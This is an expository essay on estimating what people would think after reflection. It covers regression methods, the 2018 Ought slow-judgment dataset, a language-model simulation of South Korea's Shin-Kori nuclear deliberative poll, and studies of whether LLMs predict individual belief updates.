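Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared his own regression estimates, made in the manner of Bartels and Althaus, with estimates from Fishkin's deliberative polling method. Both sets of estimates were for the same respondents, so differences between samples can't explain how closely the results matched.

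The two methods gave broadly similar estimates. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects individuals' preferences across a range of prominent policy areas, but that these effects largely cancel out across people, as they did for the tenants and homeowners above. The estimated shift in opinion as a whole was therefore usually modest, though it was substantial on a significant minority of issues.

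Sturgis takes the agreement as some support for both methods, which seems right. A regression compares different people at one time, so a difference in opinion that looks like the effect of knowledge may come from something else, such as having a bad landlord. A deliberative poll avoids comparing different people by following the same ones over time, but group pressure can then look like the effect of knowledge. There is no obvious reason these two errors would produce the same answer. Sturgis had already turned to deliberative poll data in *Political attitudes* (2002), looking for firmer evidence that information causes the differences in opinion.

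But broad similarity is easier to achieve when most collective shifts are small. If opinion really shifted by 2 points on eight issues and by 10 points on two others, the no-change baseline would be within 2 points on the first eight and would also look broadly similar to the deliberative poll. A regression is useful here if it identifies the other two issues beforehand and predicts the direction of their shifts correctly.

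### Asking a language model for an informed citizen

A researcher can now get such an estimate without a survey by giving a language model a persona prompt such as "You are a 45-year-old tenant who knows a great deal about politics." The model answers with opinions it has learned to associate with knowledgeable tenants. Treating that answer as what an uninformed tenant would think after learning more requires the same assumption Bartels made, and the bad landlord is just as much of a problem. The prompt may also change more than knowledge. Unless it specifies education and income, the model may answer as if the tenant had a degree and a good salary.

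Unlike the regression, a persona prompt gives an answer without any coefficients. Anyone who doubts the regression's 70% can see that it comes from 0.60 plus 0.10, check how many tenants those numbers are based on, and fit the equation again with another trait included. A researcher could estimate similar coefficients for the language model by prompting it with many combinations of traits and knowledge and fitting the same equation to its replies. These coefficients would describe the public as the language model represents it, and she could compare them with those from a real survey.

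She still wouldn't have error bars for what real people think. If she runs the tenant prompt 1,000 times and 70% of the replies are yes, the usual formula gives a margin of about 3 points, but that measures how consistently the model answers the prompt. Running it another 1,000 times would narrow the margin without adding any data from tenants. The survey's 20 fully informed tenants provide more direct evidence about tenants than all 1,000 replies, even though their margin is 20 points.

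## The slow-judgment dataset of 2018

A researcher can ask someone a question, give her time to think, and ask her again, rather than compare different people as the regressions do. Researchers at the University of Oxford and Ought, an organisation that studied how machine learning could support deliberation, did this thousands of times and then trained models to predict the later answers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) describe the project in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* and are unusually frank about what went wrong.

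The project aimed to find out whether many quick judgments could make up for a shortage of slow ones. According to Ought's web page *Predicting Slow Judgments*, one slow judgment could take five hours of research. Sometimes a quick judgment is just as good. For example, a student can tell within 30 seconds that a recorded lecture is inaudible, though she might need hours to discover that a fluent one is full of errors. If a model could learn when to trust the quick judgments, researchers could save the slow ones for the fluent lectures. Ought also saw the work as a simple version of the distillation step in iterated distillation and amplification.

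### Estimating and fact-checking against the clock

The project used two tasks. In the estimation task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. One question asked whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15,000,000. It isn't, because Moscow has more than 12 million people and the angle is 142.5 degrees, and multiplying the population by even 2 would exceed 15 million. A hurried reader might still find 15 million plausible because it is close to Moscow's population. People could work out the answer in their heads, but they weren't allowed to look anything up.

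In the fact-checking task, people judged statements by American politicians and journalists, such as Rob Portman's claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package passed. Participants could search the web for this task. The researchers took the correct answers from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation.

Participants judged the probability that each statement was true. In the estimation task, they had 15 seconds for a quick answer, then another 60 seconds to change it, then another 180. Their final answer was a reflected judgment after at most 4 minutes and 15 seconds of thinking alone. The fact-checking periods totaled eight minutes.

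| | Estimation | Political fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the quick, medium and slow answers | 15, 60 and 180 seconds | 30, 90 and 360 seconds |
| Web search | No | Yes |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

Only about a third of the judgments are slow ones, and the median person answered just five questions in each task. On average, two or three people answered each estimation question, and only one or two judged each political statement.

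In an earlier pilot, the researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They struggled to find a payment scheme that rewarded honest effort without tempting people to look up the answers to the estimation questions. For the main dataset, they recruited volunteers through social media. In return, Ought offered feedback on accuracy and on calibration, meaning whether claims a person called 90% likely turned out to be true about 90% of the time.

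### Predicting the slow answers

The researchers held back some of the slow answers and scored each model by how closely it predicted them:

score = average of (the person's slow answer − the predicted slow answer)².

If a person ended up at 90% and the model predicted 70%, the error was 0.2² = 0.04. Lower scores are better.

The researchers also hid, or *masked*, some of the slow answers in the training data to imitate a project that could collect only a few. Light masking left slow answers for 10% of the combinations of person and question, and heavy masking left them for 3%, which is fewer than 200 slow answers in the estimation task.

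Most of the methods came from systems that recommend films. *Nearest neighbours* finds people whose other answers resemble Alice's and predicts that she will answer as they did. *Matrix factorisation* (SVD) uses the existing answers to learn a few numbers for each person and each question, then combines those numbers to predict the missing answers. Neither method accounts for time, so the researchers treated Alice after 15 seconds and Alice after four minutes as two different people. *Neural collaborative filtering* uses a neural network to predict how a person's answer changes over time, and one version of it forced the change to follow a straight line. A *hierarchical regression* pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted a line to how they changed over time, ignoring the wording of the question and who was answering.

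For comparison, the researchers scored a forecast that always said 50%, and two "clairvoyant" forecasts that had access to the correct answer.

| Forecast | Fact-checking, no masking | Fact-checking, heavy masking | Estimation, no masking | Estimation, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
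| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Neural network, straight line | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Correct answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| People's typical answer, given the correct one | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The square roots of these scores give a typical miss in percentage points. Always answering 50% missed by about 37 points on both tasks. The best method missed by 35 points on fact-checking and 31 on estimation, so the models had learned a little. Heavy masking reduced accuracy fairly little, and the regression kept more than half of its small advantage over the 50% forecast. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that quick answers can substitute for slow ones.

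### Knowing the truth and knowing what people will conclude

It seems odd that a forecast with access to every correct answer should do worse than one that always says 50%. The reason is that people were often unsure or wrong even after several minutes. Suppose a statement is true and someone ends up giving it a probability p. The confident forecast has an error of (1 − p)² and the 50% forecast has an error of (0.5 − p)². The difference is

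(1 − p)² − (0.5 − p)² = 0.75 − p.

The same holds for false statements if p is the probability that she gives to "false". So predicting the truth with full confidence beats always predicting 50% only if people give the correct answer an average probability above 75%. On fact-checking, the difference between the two scores was 0.242 − 0.137 = 0.105, so people gave the correct answer an average probability of 64.5%, which is 10.5 percentage points below that threshold. On estimation, they gave it about 67%.

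The other clairvoyant forecast used this fact. For each statement, it predicted the typical answer people gave to true statements or to false ones, depending on which the statement was, and scored 0.112 and 0.111. Knowing the truth helps to predict people's answers, as long as the forecaster also knows that people given eight minutes move only about a third of the way from 50% to certainty.

On estimation, the regression did better still, at 0.098, although it used neither the correct answers nor the text of the questions. It used other people's answers, which contain information that the correct answers don't. If a question misleads nearly everyone, other people's answers are evidence that the next person will get it wrong too. On fact-checking, where there were fewer answers to each question, the regression did worse than the clairvoyant forecast of typical answers.

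Evans made people's own judgments the target, rather than the correct answers, because the project was about judgments that depend on preferences, which may have no correct answer. For a factual question, such as one about Ohio's job losses, a developer who wants a chatbot to answer correctly should train it on the correct answers. Evans also pointed out that the PolitiFact verdicts are expert judgments, and some are wrong. The team started a task that depended on preferences, asking machine learning researchers how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few people took part.

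Some later research on fact-checking has the opposite aim. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes models that predict professional fact-checkers' verdicts from online workers' judgments and search sessions. Such models could help to catch misinformation, but one that predicts the verdicts perfectly could still be bad at predicting what the workers themselves concluded.

### The missing no-change baseline

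The 2018 results don't include the no-change baseline, which predicts that each person's final answer will equal their quick one. A baseline that always predicts 50% is much easier to beat. The two baselines make the same prediction for anyone whose quick answer was 50%, as many people's were, but a person who says 95% after 15 seconds will probably still say something close to that after four minutes.

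The baseline might have beaten every model. It would have scored better than 0.098 on estimation if people's answers moved by less than about 31 points, by the same square-root measure as before. For example, if half the answers didn't change and the other half moved by 40 points, it would score 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. We don't know the real figure, though the researchers had a quick answer for every slow one and could have calculated it.

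They may have left it out because of how they set up the test. For each slow answer that a model had to predict, Evans and colleagues removed the same person's medium answer from the training data, and they removed her quick answer with a probability of 80%. So in about four cases out of five, the model had to predict Alice's slow answer without having seen either of her earlier ones. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can predict a stranger's reflected judgment, but a weak test of whether it can predict how her judgment will shift, which is what a developer who already has her immediate judgment needs to know.

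### Why the data disappointed

The researchers concluded that the dataset was unlikely to be a good test of methods for predicting slow judgments, mainly because the quick and slow answers were too similar. The slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

There were already signs of this in the pilot, which allowed up to 320 seconds for estimation and 540 for fact-checking. People gave four answers to each question. Evans found that between successive answers, they crossed from one side of 50% to the other 12%, 11% and then 5% of the time on fact-checking, and 13%, 13% and then 6% on estimation. Most people used much less time than they were allowed.

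Participants became more confident with reflection, which made their fact-checking answers worse by squared error. Suppose someone starts at 50% on every statement and moves to 90% confidence in whichever side she favours. If she favours the right side 65% of the time, her average squared error against the truth rises from 0.25 to 0.65 × 0.1² + 0.35 × 0.9² = 0.29. A few minutes of searching can make a person right more often but also overconfident, and a model that accurately predicts her reflected judgment has to predict the overconfidence too.

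Asking the same person twice may also have made the answers more alike. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) warns that people asked twice may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given. One way to check for this is to add a control group who give only the slow answer. If their answers differ from the slow answers of people who answered twice, some of the apparent agreement comes from wanting to be consistent.

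Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that need more research, where each extra bit of work improves the answer a little. Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Deliberation in Guesstimation*. They gave ten German students 30 seconds to guess quantities such as the number of smartphone users in Dhaka, then eight minutes to answer again with a calculator and web search. They had checked that the answers weren't freely available online. The second answers were closer to the truth in 62.9% of trials, and the size of a student's first error was only weakly related to the size of the second (a correlation of 0.26). So reflection can change answers a great deal on harder questions. But the sample was small, and the reduction in error size was statistically significant only after the researchers corrected for misread questions and typing mistakes.

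Differences between people in the 2018 data were also hard to tell from noise. The researchers ranked people by their accuracy on half of their answers, then checked their accuracy on the other half. They couldn't rule out that the top two-thirds were equally skilled. Five answers per person are too few to show that Alice is good at geography and bad at sport, so methods that look for people similar to Alice had little data to use.

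More answers might help, but they may not be enough. *Agree or Disagree*, a study of reactions to short assertions, had more than 100,000 judgments on over 2,000 assertions, yet its best predictions of individuals' judgments were only slightly better than always predicting the majority answer.

The dataset also had too few questions, fewer than 2,500 per task, for a model to learn from the wording alone which ones would confuse people. The researchers tried several language models of the time, but found it hard to train them on so little data without the models memorising it.

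### What stronger language models change

Language models have since removed much of this last problem. They have learned a lot about Moscow, clocks and American politics before they see any answers from the dataset. They can also make rough estimates, and *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) found that taking the median of several sampled answers makes those estimates more accurate, as it does with people's. A current model could come close to the clairvoyant forecast of typical answers without being given the truth. It might do better by identifying which questions are hard.

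There is some evidence that language models can predict people's judgments after reflection. For *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) wrote 45 reasoning problems with GPT-4 and collected 30 quick and 30 slow answers to each. For the quick answer, people read a premise, solved a riddle as a distraction, and then judged a conclusion under time pressure without seeing the premise again. For the slow answer, they could see both the premise and the conclusion for two minutes. Language models from 2024 and earlier, with no training on this task, predicted the most common slow answer much better than a baseline that always picked the most common label.

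The models were bad at predicting how much people disagreed. When the researchers sampled ten replies from a model, the spread was very different from that of people's answers. Asking the model to answer with various personalities, such as anxious or outgoing, brought the overall distribution closer to people's on the six-option version of the task. But Nighojkar and colleagues treated quick and slow answers as separate problems and left predicting one from the other to future work, so their study doesn't fill the gap in the 2018 results.

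A stronger model can't find differences between people that don't show up in five noisy answers. It also can't easily predict the more arbitrary steps in someone's reasoning. One student in the experiment by Salikutluk and Jäkel calculated that an Oscar-winning actress makes 120 films in her career, felt that this was too many, and changed it to 100. Another couldn't find the number of applications to one German university and used the figure for a different one. A model that has learned the right numbers may be more likely to predict them, the mistake that scored 0.242 and 0.216.

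Nobody seems to have reused the 2018 data to test a modern language model. Ought collected new judgments for its later work, including 2,722 for a study of how people evaluate arguments (Ought, 2020). It has discontinued the app that gathered the original answers, but the questions and responses are still available in a public code repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

A new test would be easy to run. A researcher could give a model the question and the person's quick answer, ask it to predict the slow one, and compare its score with the no-change baseline. The data have been online for years, so she would have to check that the model isn't reproducing responses from its training data. That training data may also include PolitiFact's verdicts, so she should separately score the statements that misled people, because on those a model that predicts the truth will give different answers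 from one that predicts people's judgments.

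## Simulating the Shin-Kori nuclear poll

The 2018 project used models to predict individuals, while later research has tested current language models on a whole panel of citizens. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, by Chaemin Jang and colleagues, mostly at the South Korean university KAIST, re-ran a real deliberative poll with language-model agents and compared the agents with the people at each stage.

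### What the real panel did

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to cancel the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 reactors. Construction was already 28.8% complete, and the public was divided. His government suspended construction and asked a citizens' panel whether to resume it. The commission running the panel telephoned 20,006 people and invited 500 of them to take part, balancing the group by sex, age and initial opinion. 471 stayed to the end.

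According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the members received a 70-page booklet and eleven video lectures, then spent three days together in October. Each of the four sessions had presentations from both sides, an hour of discussion in groups of nine or ten, and answers from experts. The commission estimated that each member spent at least 36 hours and 27 minutes on the process, according to *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (주, 이 and 박, 2019), an evaluation of this and similar polls.

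In the end, 59.5% chose to resume construction. Jung (2017) reported in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* that the margin was larger than many had expected. Moon accepted the result, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

The commission surveyed the panel several times. Jang and colleagues use the surveys from before the members received any information, after they had studied the materials, and after the three days of discussion. Their main measure is

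resume share = people choosing "resume" / (people choosing "resume" + people choosing "halt").

The panel's resume share went from 57.0% to 59.3% to 59.2%. (The official 59.5% comes from a final question on which everyone had to pick a side.)

### 498 agents in groups of six

The commission released individual records only from the first survey. Jang and colleagues sampled 498 of them to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. They turned each record into a persona prompt giving the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The prompt left out the respondent's answer about the reactors, since the first test was whether the agent would give the same answer.

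The researchers built the full set of agents with each of six models and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Each agent first had to choose privately between resuming and halting construction. It then read a summary of each side's case and chose again. The summary for resuming stressed the money already spent, the stability of the electricity supply and jobs. The summary for halting covered Fukushima, a recent earthquake near Korean reactors, and nuclear waste.

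Then the agents discussed the question in 83 groups of six. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole conversation so far and added two to four sentences. After each round it answered the survey again, and the other agents never saw its answer.

| Resume share (%) | Before information | After reading | After discussion | After monologue | Position restated | Plant renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
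| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 | 30.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 | 43.2 |

The last three columns give the final shares in control runs, which used the same agents under altered conditions.

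The agents' initial support for the reactors ranged from 29% to 89% across the six models, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5 was within sampling error of the panel's 57%. Reading the material made the real panel slightly more favourable to the reactors, but it made the agents less favourable in five of the six models. After the discussion, a majority of agents in every model favoured halting construction, the opposite of what the panel recommended.

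The no-change baseline of 57.0% missed the real result of 59.2% by 2.2 points. The simulations missed it by 10.1 to 28.6 points, and by 17.7 points on average.

Adding only the simulated shift to the real panel's first answer wouldn't have reliably predicted its final answer either. Support among Qwen-3.8-flash's agents fell by 46 points, which would have put the panel's final support at 11%. DeepSeek-V4.1 is the exception, since support rose by 1.9 points among its agents and by 2.2 in the panel. But this close match looks like luck, because support among DeepSeek's agents fell by 2.6 points when they went through the process without hearing each other and rose by 16.4 when the plant had a different name.

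### The undecided third of the panel

The resume share excludes undecided members, who made up 35.8% of the panel at the first survey and 3.3% at the last. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 of the 471 members were still undecided when the three days began, and about 13 when they ended. Those counts are rounded, but they suggest that most of the undecided members made up their minds during the three days, when the resume share moved by a tenth of a point.

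As a share of the whole panel, including the undecided, support for resuming rose from 37% (0.570 × 64.2%) to 57% (0.592 × 96.7%), and support for halting rose from 28% to 39%. Among members with an opinion, the share for resuming rose only from 57.0% to 59.2%, because those who made up their minds divided in much the same way as those who already had. These are net figures, and some members may have switched sides. According to Jung, the commission's chair told reporters that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views.

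So at least 32.5% of the panel gave a different answer at the end, and the no-change baseline is wrong about all of them. Jang and colleagues also ran a version of the survey in which agents could reserve judgment. They compared the agents' final three-way split with the panel's by *total variation distance*, the smallest share of one group that would have to answer differently for the two splits to match. After discussion, the distance was between 0.13 and 0.29, depending on the model. The distance for the no-change baseline, which repeats the panel's first answers, is 0.325, so every simulation was more accurate by this measure.

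That success comes mostly from the agents making up their minds, as people did. In five models, fewer than 10% of agents were still undecided after the discussion, compared with 27% in Claude-Haiku-5.5. But a forecaster could predict the result more accurately without any model by assuming that everyone undecided will pick a side and split 57 to 43, like the people who had already chosen. That forecast has a distance of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 that the researchers expect between two random samples from the same distribution. This rule is easier to think of after seeing the result, and it would fail in a poll where a large majority of the undecided chose the same side.

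Some of the gap at the first stage may also come from how the main survey handled undecided people. About 178 of the 498 agents were based on the records of people who hadn't chosen a side, but the survey made every agent choose. The panel's 57.0% covers only the people who chose.

### Agents that never heard each other

In the *sealed monologue*, each agent goes through the same three rounds but sees only its own earlier turns. If discussion changes opinions through persuasion, removing the other participants should remove much of the change. The final resume shares differed from those in the discussion runs by at most 9 points, and by less than 3 in four of the six models. Someone who saw only the discussion runs might have thought the agents changed their opinions because of each other's arguments, when similar changes occur without them.

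The researchers tested this more thoroughly on eight Korean policy questions about the environment and the low birth rate, using rooms with three agents on each side. For five of the six models, the average number of agents per room who ended on a given side differed by less than 0.5 between discussion and monologue. Repeating the survey with no speaking in between changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. So agents seem to drift towards one side only when they produce and reread their own arguments, but they don't need anyone else's.

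Other agents did have some effect. For GPT-6-sol, an individual room's result differed by about a third of an agent more between discussion and monologue than between two runs of the monologue. Most of this extra difference came from the one question on which the personas were really divided. This doesn't show in the averages because the differences in separate rooms largely cancel out.

It's less clear how far real panel members persuaded each other. Members were told to speak in turn and not to respond to other people's opinions. A separate committee that audited the process found that members came closer to presenting their views, with the moderator's help, than to debating them. A few people did much of the talking, although a panel member interviewed by 주 and colleagues thought that everyone had a fair chance to speak. The audit also found that opinions on the reactors became more varied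 in 87.5% of the small groups. In the simulated rooms on the policy questions, opinions usually became less varied, with an even split turning into a clear majority. To measure how much the group discussions mattered in 2017, the commission would have needed a second panel that read the booklet and heard the experts but never met in small groups.

### Restated positions and labelled arguments

Another control is to remind each agent of its position. On the policy questions, between 40% and 49% of agents changed sides over three rounds when they had no reminder. Adding one line to the first speaking prompt, such as "You support the first position", reduced this to between 0% and 15%. Having the agent argue for its position in an opening statement worked about as well.

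The effect seems to depend on the agent's own statements. In a smaller run with GPT-6-sol, agents that had argued for their assigned side never changed sides, even when the researchers hid an ally's statements from the final survey. When they hid the agent's own statements, 47% changed sides. Agents changed sides often without a reminder and rarely with one, so how often they did so is poor evidence of open-mindedness or conviction. The model may be treating the reminder as an instruction.

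Each Shin-Kori agent was reminded of the real person's first answer, unless that person had been undecided. All six models ended closer to the panel, with errors of 5.4 to 16.0 points, but mostly because agents copied the reminder. Depending on the model, between 30% and 49% of the reminded agents had chosen the other side after reading, and at least 88% of those ended up on the side in the reminder. If all the reminded GPT-6-sol agents had followed their reminders and the others had voted like the average GPT-6-sol agent after reading, the expected resume share would have been 0.642 × 57.0% + 0.358 × 42.0% = 51.6%, close to the 51.4% in the full simulation. Nearly all the information came from the first survey, and using that survey's result as the prediction would have been more accurate.

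After the reading stage, the researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position. They kept the wording the same but either left the argument unlabeled or attributed it to another participant, an expert, or the agent's own last turn. Without a label, 75% of GPT-6-sol's agents switched to the argument's side. The share was 34% when the argument was attributed to an expert, 18% when it was attributed to another participant, and 93% when it was attributed to the agent itself.

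In all six models, agents switched less often for a participant's argument than for the same argument without a label. This rules out one explanation of the monologue result, that the agents' arguments were too weak to persuade anyone, because many more agents switched when the same words had no participant's name attached. The response to the agent's "own" words probably has little to do with persuasion, because an agent that sees itself arguing for resumption in its last turn has in effect been told which side it is on.

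The agents' response to the expert label doesn't match the human panel very well either. In the 2017 surveys, nuclear experts were the only source that panel members rated above 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness, ahead of the government, the media, the power industry and campaign groups. But the agents were less likely to follow an argument labelled as an expert's than one with no source given.

### A plant under another name

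All six models could recall the panel's recommendation, so a simulation could succeed by repeating it. To test for this, Jang and colleagues renamed Shin-Kori 5 and 6 "Garam units 1 and 2", removed the date, and disguised the nearby places. If knowledge of the real outcome had been distorting the simulation, these changes should have brought the agents closer to the panel. But no model came more than 2 points closer, and three moved further away.

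This rules out memory as an explanation for the failure, though memory may have reduced some of the errors. GPT-6-luna's final share fell from 45.0% to 18.7% under the new name, and Claude-Haiku-5.5's from 36.9% to 20.3%. Perhaps the real name moved these models' answers closer to the known result. It may also have indicated that the plant was partly built, which would matter most at the first survey, before the models read the summaries. A model could still have recognised the case under the new name, because the summaries included the real construction costs and the Gyeongju earthquake. A more convincing test would use a poll that took place after the models' training ended.

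### The same models against national surveys

The Shin-Kori agents started from the wrong opinions, and separate persona tests suggest that this problem isn't limited to nuclear power. The researchers gave 640 invented Korean personas a choice between two positions on each of the eight policy questions, taken from two national surveys. The average gap between the personas and the public ranged from 23 to 31 percentage points across the six models.

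Nearly every GPT-6-sol persona preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave pay, for example, while only 61% of real respondents did. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction of the difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. The personas did no better on the original survey questions, which had five to nine options. On three of those questions, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with the same traits.

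GPT-6-sol's average gap was 41 points with no persona. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30, but a full life story didn't reduce it further, leaving it at 31. American personas compared with Pew surveys had a similar gap of 33 points, so the problem isn't confined to Korean prompts.

The Shin-Kori agents were better at ranking groups by their support. Where real groups differed by more than 5 points in the first survey, the models ranked them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. One likely reason is that the agents' profiles included party support, which the other personas lacked, and nuclear policy was a partisan issue. Their estimates of a group's support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average. A researcher could use such agents to guess which groups will be more favourable, but not how much more.

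### How fair the comparison was

Each agent's profile contained only five facts about the person it represented, none of them about that person's priorities. Kim and colleagues found that members who gave more weight to a stable supply and the cost of electricity tended to choose to resume, while those more concerned with safety and the environment tended to choose to halt. Two office workers of the same age and party in Busan could easily have different priorities. Richer profiles might therefore help. The failure of the life stories doesn't rule this out, because they were invented and may not have contained the facts that matter.

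The agents also deliberated with much less information than the panel, as the researchers acknowledge. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, while the panel had 70 pages and eleven lectures, and no expert answered the agents' questions. The researchers wrote the summaries, so it's possible that their selection of arguments, and not the models' reaction to them, accounts for the fall in support after reading. Giving the same summaries to a sample of real Koreans would show whether it does. But a richer discussion couldn't correct the first survey, where five of the models were off by at least 10 points before the agents had read or discussed anything.

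The agents may also have turned a general unease about nuclear power into a vote to halt construction. By the end, 53.2% of the real panel wanted to reduce the country's use of nuclear power in the long run, even though most wanted these two reactors finished. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, concludes that members saw resumption as the practical option while alternatives weren't ready. Jang and colleagues could check whether the agents made this mistake by asking them the long-run question too.

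Without individual records from the later surveys, nobody can tell whether the agents that changed their answers represented the people who changed theirs. The simulation also covered only one poll, and the panel's 2.2-point shift is smaller than the final survey's 3.5-point margin of error. Because the resume share moved so little, the poll is a good test of whether a model invents a shift, and all but one or two of these models did. It can't show whether any of them would predict a large shift when one happens.

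### Arguments without a public

The simulated discussions read like real deliberation. On the policy questions, GPT-6-sol's agents responded to a specific earlier point in 70% of first-round turns and 94% of third-round turns, according to two other language models that scored the transcripts. The average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 over the whole discussion, and 76% of agents gave reasons for both sides.

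These results do not show whether anyone was persuaded. Rooms in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well as the others on nearly every measure, and so did the monologues on the measures that apply to them. Jang and colleagues therefore treat three abilities as separate, each needing its own evidence: representing a population's opinions, changing one's mind in response to others, and producing arguments. A model can be good at producing arguments but poor at the other two.

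The researchers suggest using simulated debate to surface arguments and perspectives for people to consider. An argument can be worth reading even if the agent that produced it doesn't resemble any real voter. But the researchers had no record of the arguments that real citizens made, so they couldn't check whether the agents made the same ones. Even a long list of reasons may leave out the one that matters most to people living near the plant.

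The 2017 poll offers material for such a check. In the final survey, members wrote down what the government should do if construction resumed and if it stopped. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, sorted these answers by topic and were surprised to find 189 mentions of local people, companies and land, the third most common topic after nuclear power and renewables. Many members asked for compensation for residents, although the booklet and lectures had barely mentioned it. Kim and Yim trace the concern to the closing presentation against the reactors, which described residents near another plant who had camped in protest for years to demand relocation. The summaries given to the agents didn't include that subject. A researcher could check how often the agents raise it on their own, and how many of the panel's other concerns they miss.

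## Predicting who changes their mind after reading or discussing arguments

Jang and colleagues could compare their agents with the final Shin-Kori panel only at the group level. Other researchers have records of the same people's views before and after they read or discussed an argument, so they can check whether a model predicts which people change their minds, and by how much.

### Three Reddit comments

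In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then read three comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite strangers to argue them out of a view, and rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they found them. Reading three comments alone is a very light form of reflection.

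Six language models then imitated each participant. The prompt included the person's demographic details, scores on a short personality test, familiarity with the topic and starting stance, followed by the same three comments. With 391 people and three topics, each model made 1,173 predictions that the researchers could check against real answers.

| Model | Average difference (people minus model) | Mean absolute error |
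|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's average differed significantly from the human average under the researchers' corrected threshold. GPT-5-Mini's average was the closest because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but its individual errors were the second largest.

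The individual errors need a comparison with the no-change baseline, whose mean absolute error is exactly the average size of people's changes. Pohl and colleagues show that average only in a chart and don't use it as a baseline. They do report that the size of the changes had a standard deviation of 0.87, but this leaves a lot of room. Here are three invented distributions that all have that standard deviation:

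| Moved 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points | Error of the no-change baseline | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 24% | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0.59 | None |
| 50% | 33% | 13% | 3% | 1% | 0.72 | Gemini and Claude |
| 40% | 42% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 0.84 | All except Llama |

We can't yet tell from the model's error of 0.64 on a five-point scale whether it has learned anything about who changes their mind. The answer depends mostly on how many people kept their stance. The data are public, so anyone could settle the question by averaging 1,173 differences.

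Every participant read comments, so the study also has no control group to show how much people's answers would have changed if they had been asked again without reading any. Some of the 0.64 is probably noise that no model could predict.

### Too neutral, too many small changes

Most of the models overestimated how many people would choose the neutral midpoint after reading and underestimated how many would choose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

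Simulated people were also more likely than real people to change their stance at all, but those who changed tended to move less. The average change was only slightly larger for simulated people, so a researcher who looked only at that average would miss both errors.

A model can identify everyone who changes their mind, and in which direction, but still do no better than a no-change baseline if it also predicts small changes for people who keep their stance. Suppose six of ten people keep their stance and four move up by 2 points. A model predicts a 1-point increase for those four and for four of the others. The actual and predicted average changes are both 0.8 points. The model is wrong by 1 point for eight people, so its mean absolute error is 0.8. The no-change baseline is wrong by 2 points for four people, so its error is also 0.8.

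The models were no better than chance at predicting which comments people found convincing. Pohl and colleagues compared each participant's ranking with the ranking a model gave when imitating that participant, using Kendall's τ, the same measure that Goyal and colleagues used for opinion mixing. Random rankings average 0, and the six models averaged between −0.04 and 0.02. The task was difficult partly because people disagreed, and some ranked a comment first that others ranked last. The models gave much the same ranking whichever person they were imitating. But a model would still have scored above zero if it had identified the comments people found slightly more convincing on average.

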